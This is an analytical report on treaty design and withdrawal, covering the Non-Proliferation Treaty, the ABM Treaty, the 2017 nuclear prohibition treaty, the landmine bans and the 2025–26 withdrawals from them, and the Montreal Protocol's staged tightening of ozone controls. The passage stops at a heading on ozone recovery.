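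In May 1995, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. As part of the same package, they agreed to finish a comprehensive nuclear test ban by 1996, strengthen the treaty's reviews and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association, American support for the test ban was crucial to the extension. Negotiators finished the test ban's text in 1996, but the parties had not promised a date for it to enter into force. The Middle East zone still does not exist. The non-nuclear states made a permanent concession in exchange for promises that the nuclear states could leave unfinished.

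Still, short extensions would have been risky, because each renewal would have given governments a reason to prepare for the treaty's end, and a country that fears its neighbour may start preparing early. Permanence made it easier for non-nuclear states to rely on each other's commitments, which is a large part of the treaty's value to them, whatever the nuclear powers do.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on the spread of nuclear weapons is fairly good. Only four states outside the original five now have them, and three of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined in 1991. Progress on disarmament has been more uneven. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) cites a Swedish research institute's figure of 12,241 for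 January 2025. Most of the reduction came after the Cold War, through American and Russian decisions and bilateral treaties.

The last of those treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had already used the single five-year extension it allowed. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. DiNanno argued that a further extension would have been a mistake anyway, because the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or any of China's, and China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia now have no binding limits on their long-range arsenals for the first time since 1972, as the president of the UN General Assembly noted in UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Article VI does not clearly prohibit either state from building more weapons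 while it says it is still willing to negotiate.

The NPT's five-yearly review is now the main occasion for other states to press the nuclear-weapon states. The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended without agreement on 22 May, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

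Delegates had already weakened the draft to try to get it adopted, removing text that expressed concern about North Korea and a direct call for talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News. Adoption would therefore have changed little. Viet nevertheless called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". All obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty continue, and the next review is due in 2031.

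### Leaving to protect "supreme interests"

The supreme-interests clause in the biological and chemical conventions comes from the 1963 test ban. The United States wanted to be able to withdraw from that treaty, mainly because it expected China to test. Later negotiators kept the wording but changed the procedure.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | Use of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
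| Partial test ban, 1963 | Three months | No | None |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | Yes, and it must inform the UN Security Council | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | Yes | United States, 2001 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Six months | Yes, and it must inform the Security Council | Not in force |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | Twelve months, or longer during war | Yes | None |

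North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared and asked to see two more sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing American military exercises and the inspectors' demands. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but threatened no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme.

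That agreement broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of its earlier notice remained. The NPT does not provide for pausing a notice, and many governments thought a new three-month notice was necessary. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate and that the United States regards North Korea as a party in violation. The legal dispute has had little practical effect. North Korea exploded its first bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until that year.

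A longer notice period would probably not have prevented this. Other governments had known about the problem for more than ten years but could not agree on what to do. The more serious weakness is that a state can build up nuclear material and expertise as a member, then leave when it is close to a weapon. It remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, but the treaty does not require it to return technology it acquired for peaceful use.

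The United States used the clause in different circumstances. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to two sites each at first, and to one each from 1974. The idea was that if either side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more to get through. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that Russia was no longer an enemy.

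Russia called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but did not dispute the right to leave. The spread of missiles had gone on for years, so it is doubtful that it was an "extraordinary event" in the ordinary sense, but the withdrawal clause let the departing state decide. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads that had never entered into force. In 2018 President Putin presented new weapons, including Burevestnik and Poseidon, as a response to American missile defence and the end of the ABM Treaty. Russia may have wanted some of them anyway, but the American withdrawal gave it a public justification.

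North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001. Both had to give reasons, which informed other governments but did not restrain either state from leaving. Notice periods gave the other governments time to bargain. Bargaining worked for a while with North Korea, which was offered something in return for staying. The United States had already decided that it preferred missile defences to the treaty, and Russia had little to offer that might change its mind.

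### The prohibition treaty of 2017

Frustrated with Article VI, many non-nuclear states wrote a ban without the nuclear powers. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021. Its parties promise never under any circumstances to develop, test, produce, possess or use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone else do what the treaty bans. The treaty allows no reservations.

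A nuclear-armed state may join before or after it destroys its weapons. If it joins before, it must take them off operational status at once and destroy them on an agreed schedule. In 2022 the parties set a maximum of ten years for this, which is similar to the chemical convention's timetable. The treaty leaves the choice of inspectors to a later decision, and no nuclear-armed state has helped to design the inspection system.

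Article 17 makes the treaty harder to leave than the NPT. The withdrawing state must cite extraordinary events and give twelve months' notice. If it is a party to an armed conflict when the twelve months end, it stays bound until it is no longer in one, a rule similar to that of the mine ban. For example, if a state gives notice in January, a neighbour invades in November and the war is still going on the following January, the state remains bound even though it gave notice before it was attacked.

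The withdrawal rule stops governments from leaving at the moment they are most tempted to use or acquire the weapon. But a state that expects a war can leave early, and one that believes its survival is at stake may simply violate the treaty. A long war also keeps a state bound indefinitely, which could discourage threatened states from joining. No party has yet given notice of withdrawal, so the rule remains untested.

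By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme that matches communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. In their declaration, they called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines and urged nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control as they adopt artificial intelligence.

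Supporters want the treaty to make nuclear weapons as unacceptable as chemical and biological ones, so that governments find them harder to justify and companies find them less attractive to finance. They do not expect it to disarm anyone by itself. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claims in PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* that the growing membership increases pressure on nuclear-armed states and their allies. She also credits the conference with some influence over a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law. Both governments acted during the conference or within about a week of it, which suggests a link, but veterans and other victims had campaigned for such measures for decades.

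Critics answer that no government has given up any warheads because of the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that a ban ignored the threats that made deterrence necessary. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* found that 29 of the 30 allies under American nuclear protection opposed the treaty in 2022. Some critics add that public pressure works mainly in democracies, so it could weaken Western governments while leaving Russia, China and North Korea unaffected.

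The critics have been right about arsenals so far. Stigma may work slowly, as it did with poison gas, but gas had limited military value, while nuclear-armed governments believe their weapons prevent invasion. Because those governments have steadily opposed the ban, it is also unlikely to become customary law that binds them. The treaty still adds to the obligations of its members, nearly all of which had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. A member of both treaties that gave notice of withdrawal from each on the same day could leave the NPT after three months, but the 2017 ban would bind it for at least nine months more, and for longer if it was at war when that period ended.

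## Landmines: from rules on use to a total ban, and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near it, and it can remain live for decades after a war. In 1980 states agreed on a treaty that restricted how armies could use these mines, and the largest military powers eventually joined it. In 1997 governments banned the mines altogether, without those powers. Five countries left the ban in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack, and Ukraine announced that it had suspended the ban during its war with Russia.

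### The 1980 convention and its optional protocols

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concluded in Geneva in October 1980, is a framework convention whose main text covers membership, amendment and withdrawal, while separate protocols restrict particular weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may decline the others. In the White House's *Message from POTUS transmitting the CCW Protocol I and Protocol II* (1994), for example, President Clinton asked the Senate to approve the protocols on mines and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, but not the one on incendiary weapons. Members have since added protocols, including one on blinding lasers, and have discussed autonomous weapons.

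The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an amendment or a new protocol. A government that relies on a weapon therefore risks little by joining the talks, which helps explain why the United States, Russia, China and India all belong. But the results rarely go further than the most reluctant member will accept.

The original mines protocol regulated use and left states free to make, keep and sell mines. It prohibited armies from using mines against civilians or scattering them indiscriminately, and required armies to record the location of planned minefields. It did not apply to most civil wars, although fighters in Cambodia, Angola and other internal conflicts were laying huge numbers of mines. It also did not firmly require anyone to clear the mines afterwards.

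In 1993 France asked for a conference to strengthen these rules. The first session, in Vienna in 1995, ended without agreement, and members adopted an amended protocol only on 3 May 1996. It made four main changes:

- The rules now applied in civil wars.
- Every anti-personnel mine had to contain enough metal for a common detector to find it.
- Mines that an army scattered from a distance, or laid outside marked and guarded areas, had to destroy themselves. At least 90 per cent had to do so within 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days.
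- Each party became responsible for clearing the mines it had used, as the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the use of Mines* (1980) sets out in its amended text.

States could delay meeting the technical requirements for up to nine years. Supporters of a ban also objected that the amendment treated mines as acceptable if they were modern enough. Rich armies could buy self-destructing mines, while poorer armies and rebel groups would probably keep using cheap ones.

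### Leaving the consensus forum

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1996 several dozen governments supported a ban. Canada invited interested states to a meeting in Ottawa that October. According to a United Nations history (2010), the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for a treaty by the end of 1997 at the closing session. Austria already had a draft, which it sent to governments in November.

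Governments that supported a ban organised the talks themselves, and at the final conference in Oslo a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no single state could block it. The United States proposed amendments there that would have given it an exemption for Korea, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines in some of its anti-tank systems, a long transition period and an easier way to withdraw if a state's supreme interests were at risk. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the other delegations overwhelmingly rejected these amendments. The United States did not sign the treaty.

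The Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, was adopted on 18 September 1997. In December, 122 governments signed it, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page by Cambodia's mine-clearance agency, CMAC. It entered into force on 1 March 1999. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join. Their armies hold the largest stocks of mines, and they are still bound by the weaker 1996 protocol.

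### The terms of the Ottawa Convention

Treaty members may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The text in *Convention of the Prohibition of the Use Stockpiling Production and Transfer* (2018) also forbids them to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. They may still have anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by remote control, and may keep a few anti-personnel mines for training.

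A state must destroy its stockpile within four years of joining and clear its mined areas within ten, though other members can grant more time for clearance. The Convention permits no reservations. It has no permanent inspectors and relies on annual reports from each government, but members can vote to send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation.

To withdraw from the total ban, a state must fully explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months later or, if the state is at war then, when the war ends. The wartime rule has a precedent in Article 9 of the 1980 convention, which requires a year's notice and also prevents a state from leaving during a war (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984).

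### Stockpiles and casualties

Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 157 of the 162 report having none left, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in violation of the Convention. Since 1999, 32 members have cleared all known minefields from their territory, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026.

The casualty record is more mixed. The campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor* counted about 9,000 deaths and injuries in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere then pushed the total up. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* gives totals of 7,093 for 2020 and about 4,700 for 2022. The total has since risen every year, reaching 6,929 in 2025, including 1,955 deaths. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known, and half of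 the civilians whose age was known were children.

These figures are a poor measure of whether members obey the ban. They include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, and the two countries with the most casualties in 2025, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), are not members. Syria's number rose by more than half, largely because refugees returned to land that was already dangerous (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). The destruction of stockpiles is better evidence of the Convention's effect, because governments gave up mines that their armies could have used.

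### Five withdrawals near Russia

No state left the Ottawa Convention in its first 26 years. The dates below come from the United Nations' official membership record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*.

| State | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
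| Lithuania | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia and cited the threat from it as their reason. Estonia officially explained, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), that security in the region had deteriorated badly since it joined and that Russia's war against Ukraine posed an "existential threat" to neighbouring states. It wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action" and believed that mines, combined with other weapons, could restrict an invading army's movements. It called its withdrawal "limited and proportionate" and promised to keep observing the general rules that protect civilians in war. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* reports that Finland also cited its deteriorating security.

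Poland presented its withdrawal as part of Eastern Shield, a programme of fortifications along its borders with Russia and Belarus. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mail.ru's *СМИ*.

Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number that the Convention's members have together destroyed. Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining. Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire mines.

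Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous in the ground. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, describes the convention as inspired by the mine ban, and it has the same six-month notice period and rule on leaving in wartime. Lithuania's parliament approved withdrawal in July 2024, the government gave notice that September, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave. The government argued that Russia used cluster munitions and that Lithuania's forces needed every effective means of defence. Critics warned that other treaties would be next. Lithuania gave notice under the mine ban less than four months after leaving the convention, though Russia's war is a more likely cause of the later withdrawals than Lithuania's example.

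### Ukraine's claim to have suspended the ban

Ukraine, which ratified the Convention in 2005, could not withdraw in the same way because it was at war. Russia never joined the Convention and has used anti-personnel mines extensively since invading in 2022. In June 2025 Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that the Convention put the country in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*). Ukraine initially moved towards withdrawal, but in July parliament approved a suspension until Russia's aggression has completely stopped (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*).

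Ukraine's one-sentence message to the UN on 18 July refers to the Vienna Convention in general and dates the suspension from 17 July, as the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) shows. But the Ukrainian law relies on Article 62, the rule on a fundamental change of circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine suspends vital mine ban treaty* (2025).

Ukraine had qualified its obligations before, but on narrower grounds. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* reproduces notes from 2016 and 2018 in which Ukraine stated that it could not guarantee compliance in territory under Russian occupation. The suspension is meant to free Ukraine's own army from the convention everywhere.

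Writing for the Lieber Institute, Robert Kolb considers a further argument in Ukraine's favour, that a state allowed to leave a treaty should perhaps also be allowed the milder step of suspending it. But the suspension would then have to meet the conditions for leaving, so it could start only once the war was over. Kolb also doubts that war counts as a change of circumstances under a treaty written partly for war. He leaves some room for the change-of-circumstances argument because the Ottawa Convention is primarily a disarmament treaty, and Ukraine may have joined on the assumption that it would not have to fight a mine-using enemy at a disadvantage.

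Switzerland decided on 15 October 2025 to object formally to Ukraine's suspension, according to Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines, but said that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect. A few other states also objected. When the members rejected the suspension that December, they also called on Ukraine to keep working with them as a member, according to Mine Action Review's *Anti-personnel mines*. The members' shared interpretation carries legal weight, but no court has ruled on the question.

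The decision did not change what happened on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch reported in November 2026 that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including drone-delivered types. Ukraine had not given notice of withdrawal by August 2026, so it remains a member while openly violating the ban, and the other members have not penalized it.

By the end of 2026 the Convention had 162 members, down from 166 before the five withdrawals. Lebanon has joined since. Cambodia, like Ukraine, was a member under suspicion. Thailand accused it of laying new mines along their disputed border in 2025, which Cambodia denies.

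### Are the mines worth their cost?

The withdrawing governments reason that if Russia attacks, its army will use anti-personnel mines whether or not its neighbours do. In RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsakhkna, rejects limits on weapons "that the adversary does not observe". The Baltic states have small armies and little territory to give up while they wait for allied troops. Mines could slow an invader at a fairly low cost, and being known to have them may deter an attack.

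Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, argues in UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* that a war would bring mines to Polish soil in any case, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian. She also claims that Ukraine used almost three million anti-personnel mines early in the invasion and that they significantly delayed Russian forces. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian foreign ministry's statement in June 2025 that the country had faithfully fulfilled its obligations since ratifying the convention. One of the two accounts must be wrong, so her figure is weak evidence of what the mines achieved.

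Critics reply that mines harm the people they are meant to protect, because a defending army lays them on its own land. Families may not be able to return home or farm for years after the fighting ends. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, also doubts the military value of mines. In The Insider's report, she suggests that the withdrawing governments want to show voters they are doing something, and asks how mines could protect anyone against drones.

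Mines cannot stop drones, but Russia still attacks on foot, often in small groups, and minefields slow soldiers down, which partly answers Gabelnick's question. The stronger objection to withdrawal is that the Convention still allows anti-vehicle mines, which caused much of the delay when minefields held up Ukraine's offensive in 2023. Anti-personnel mines mainly make it harder for soldiers to advance on foot or to clear the other mines by hand. That may be a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the value of minefields as a whole, which supporters of withdrawal often cite.

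The danger to civilians also depends on how an army uses the mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland are still parties to the 1996 protocol, so they must record minefields, protect civilians and clear the mines afterwards. A disciplined army that stores mines in peacetime is likely to harm fewer people than the forces in Myanmar, where both sides lay mines widely. But records are hard to keep under fire, especially when drones or rockets scatter the mines. Russia is also a party to the protocol and has broken many of the same rules.

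The purpose of the ban is also in dispute. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, points out in Scoop's *Adhering To Bans On Mines Only In Peace Time Will Not Work* (2025) that states wrote the Convention mainly to govern conduct in war. If members leave whenever war seems likely, the Convention will protect civilians only where few people would have laid mines anyway. At least 22 members expressed concern about the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The departing governments can answer that they never promised to stay forever and that they followed the procedure all members had accepted. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in. A border with Russia therefore does not by itself determine whether a state leaves, although Norway's is short and remote.

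### Does a wartime exit rule drive states out early?

The rule against leaving in wartime gives a threatened state a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. If Russia had attacked a week earlier, Poland would have remained a party until the war ended, even though it had given notice the previous August. A government that wants to leave before a possible invasion must therefore give notice at least six months ahead, before it knows whether the invasion will happen. When the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022, Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, so it had probably been unable to leave for eight years.

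But the rule was probably not the main cause of the five withdrawals. The Convention bans production and storage as well as use, and an army needs mines, trained soldiers and plans before a war begins. Finland, which does not expect to start production until 2028, would have had to leave in peacetime even if the Convention had let members withdraw on the day of an invasion. Estonia cited deterrence and flexibility in its explanation to the UN, but not the wartime rule. The incentive to leave early would be clearer under a ban on use alone, because members could keep their stockpiles and wait to see whether they needed them.

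Without the rule, Ukraine could have left lawfully six months after giving notice, as could any other member that was attacked. Because of the rule, Ukraine's mine use is a violation, and its duties to destroy stockpiles and clear minefields continue during and after the war. This gives the other members a basis for pressing Ukraine, but it has not kept Ukrainian forces from using mines. The rule seems better at preserving obligations for after a war than at controlling an army fighting for its country's survival.

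Kolb raises another possible drawback, that states may refuse to join treaties they cannot leave when attacked. Lebanon is a counterexample because it joined during a conflict, on 1 May 2026. The Convention became binding on it that November. But Lebanon already had many minefields to clear and may have valued help with clearance more than the option of using mines. States that count on mines for their defence, such as South Korea, were staying out long before Ukraine's case drew attention to the exit rule.

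## The Montreal Protocol: modest first limits that were tightened into a phase-out

The staged restrictions on nuclear testing and landmines stalled, but those on chemicals that damage the ozone layer went much further. Governments began in 1985 with a promise to do research, and from 1996 industrial countries could no longer make or import the main chemicals for their own use, apart from agreed exemptions.

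The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift up to this layer. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, do similar damage by releasing bromine.

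### A convention without cuts

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. The text (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985) requires parties to cooperate in research, monitor the ozone layer and exchange information. Parties must also control activities "should it be found" that these damage the layer or are likely to, but the Convention sets no limit on any chemical.

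The negotiators had tried to agree on a CFC protocol at the same time. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict spray cans, which several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its factories room to grow. The conference ended without a protocol, but it passed a resolution asking the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to continue the talks and authorising another conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987" (UNEP, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act*, 1985).

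Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. They had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but the finding made delay harder to defend. Governments met the resolution's 1987 deadline. The disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline, but the news from Antarctica probably did more to hurry governments than the resolution's deadline did.

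### The limits of 1987

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, covered five CFCs and three halons. According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), parties had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production. The protocol required only a freeze for halons, starting in 1992.

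The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. To add up different chemicals, a government multiplies the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much it damages the ozone layer compared with the same weight of CFC-11. Thus 100 tonnes of CFC-113 counted as 80, and 100 tonnes of halon-1301 counted as 1,000. The limits applied to the total for each group, so a country could cut whichever CFCs were cheapest to replace.

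The 50 per cent cut would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it. Stopping it required two-thirds of the votes cast, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of all the parties' consumption. In the nuclear test talks, by contrast, any one of the main powers could prevent the next step by refusing to sign.

The Protocol allows no reservations. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. This requirement ensured that large consumers took part. Unlike the comprehensive test ban, the Protocol did not name countries whose consent was essential. A party can withdraw on a year's notice after its first four years, but Finke notes that no state has left either ozone treaty. Finke would borrow the two-step form for AI, but with limits already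 in force in the first stage.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties must review the controls at least every four years, with advice from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. They can then change the controls in two ways.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Tighten limits on a chemical already covered | Add chemicals or new kinds of obligation |
| Adoption | Consensus if possible, otherwise a special two-thirds majority | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds majority |
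| Whom it binds | Every party | Only parties that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after formal notice | After enough parties have ratified it |

A government that joins the Protocol accepts in advance that others may tighten the Protocol's limits, so adjustments largely avoid the need for fresh consent at each step. In return, the voting rule protects the main groups of countries. In 1987 the majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The current text, in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), instead requires majorities among both developing and industrial countries. Governments have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, but a government that objects knows that the others could outvote it.

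Adjustments also take effect faster than amendments. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that adjustments adopted in London on 29 June 1990 entered into force on 7 March 1991. An amendment from the same meeting, which added further CFCs and two solvents, did not take effect until August 1992. The parties have often used both methods together, including in 1997, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997).

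### CFCs from freeze to phase-out

The original five CFCs show how quickly the limits tightened. The percentages below are ceilings on consumption in industrial countries, compared with 1986.

| Meeting | Schedule |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

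The parties to the Montreal Protocol first agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and within five years they had agreed to end it by 1996. The evidence changed in those years. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica in 1987 tied the ozone loss to chlorine, and in March 1988 a scientific panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too. That month DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

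Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. They froze their CFC use in 1999, halved it by 2005 and ended it by 2010. Factories in industrial countries could keep supplying them until 2010, within limits that also fell to zero. Smugglers exploited this legal trade that continued alongside the ban. In the mid-1990s they brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, often labelled as recycled material.

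Industry replaced some CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. The parties allowed HCFCs as a temporary substitute and then restricted them too. Industrial countries had to stop using them by 2020, apart from small amounts mainly for servicing old equipment, and developing countries must do so by 2030. Chemical companies had moved to uncapped products, much as designers under the naval treaties kept finding ships that the limits did not cover, but the ozone treaty had a working procedure for bringing those products under control.

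### Pressure to join and help to comply

The Protocol discourages countries from staying outside it by restricting their trade with parties. Starting in 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties, and starting in 1993, they had to ban exports to them. They also had to ban imports from non-parties of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would therefore lose many of its customers. However, the parties could exempt a non-party that proved it was obeying the limits.

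The trade rules also put pressure on parties that decline an amendment. A party that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so it cannot trade the chemical freely with parties that have accepted them.

India and China had objected that rich countries caused most of the damage and would profit from selling the replacements. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. China joined the protocol the following year and India in 1992. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology is inadequate may notify the other parties, who cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case.

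The Fund is now under strain. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. Before the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the next three years would require $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million. If projects fall short, developing countries will have a stronger case for relying on the financial condition.

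Industrial countries have missed deadlines too. After the Soviet economy collapsed, Russia and several of its neighbours could not end CFC production by 1996. The other parties agreed on new schedules, restricted Russian exports and helped arrange foreign funding to close the factories. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. The other parties treated the openly acknowledged delay as a problem to manage and did not abandon their own commitments, as was also the case when chemical weapons were destroyed late.

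### Exemptions for essential and critical uses

Even after a phase-out date, the parties may allow production for uses they agree are essential. They decided in 1992 that a use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. The best-known example was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. Exemptions for inhalers lasted into the 2010s, while manufacturers developed and tested replacements.

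Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, was harder to eliminate. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992. Industrial countries froze consumption at the 1991 level from 1995, cut it to 30 per cent of that level by 2003 and were due to reach zero in 2005. But the treaty allowed exceptions for "critical uses". For a use to qualify, a government had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market, that no feasible alternative was available, and that the government was trying to find one.

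As 2005 approached, the United States asked for large exemptions for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting in 2003 and held an extraordinary one in March 2004. They eventually approved about 16,000 tonnes for industrial countries in 2005, including about 9,500 for the United States. The American exemption equalled around 37 per cent of the country's 1991 consumption, more than the 30 per cent limit for 2004, although some of it had to come from existing stocks.

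The exemption, which had looked like a way to cancel the ban, shrank nearly every year because governments had to reapply and a technical committee examined whether alternatives had become available. The last critical-use exemption for American farmers was for less than 250 tonnes in 2016. By the early 2020s the parties were approving only a few dozen tonnes a year worldwide.

By contrast, the Protocol does not limit methyl bromide used for quarantine or for treating goods before shipment, so governments don't have to apply for an exemption. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for decades, partly because importing countries often insist on fumigation with methyl bromide. But the comparison also suggests that an exception is more likely to shrink if it expires and its users have to justify renewing it. The right to retaliate with poison gas had no expiry date and states did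 not have to justify keeping it, and many kept it for more than 60 years.

### Ozone recovery and the CFC-11 emissions of 2018

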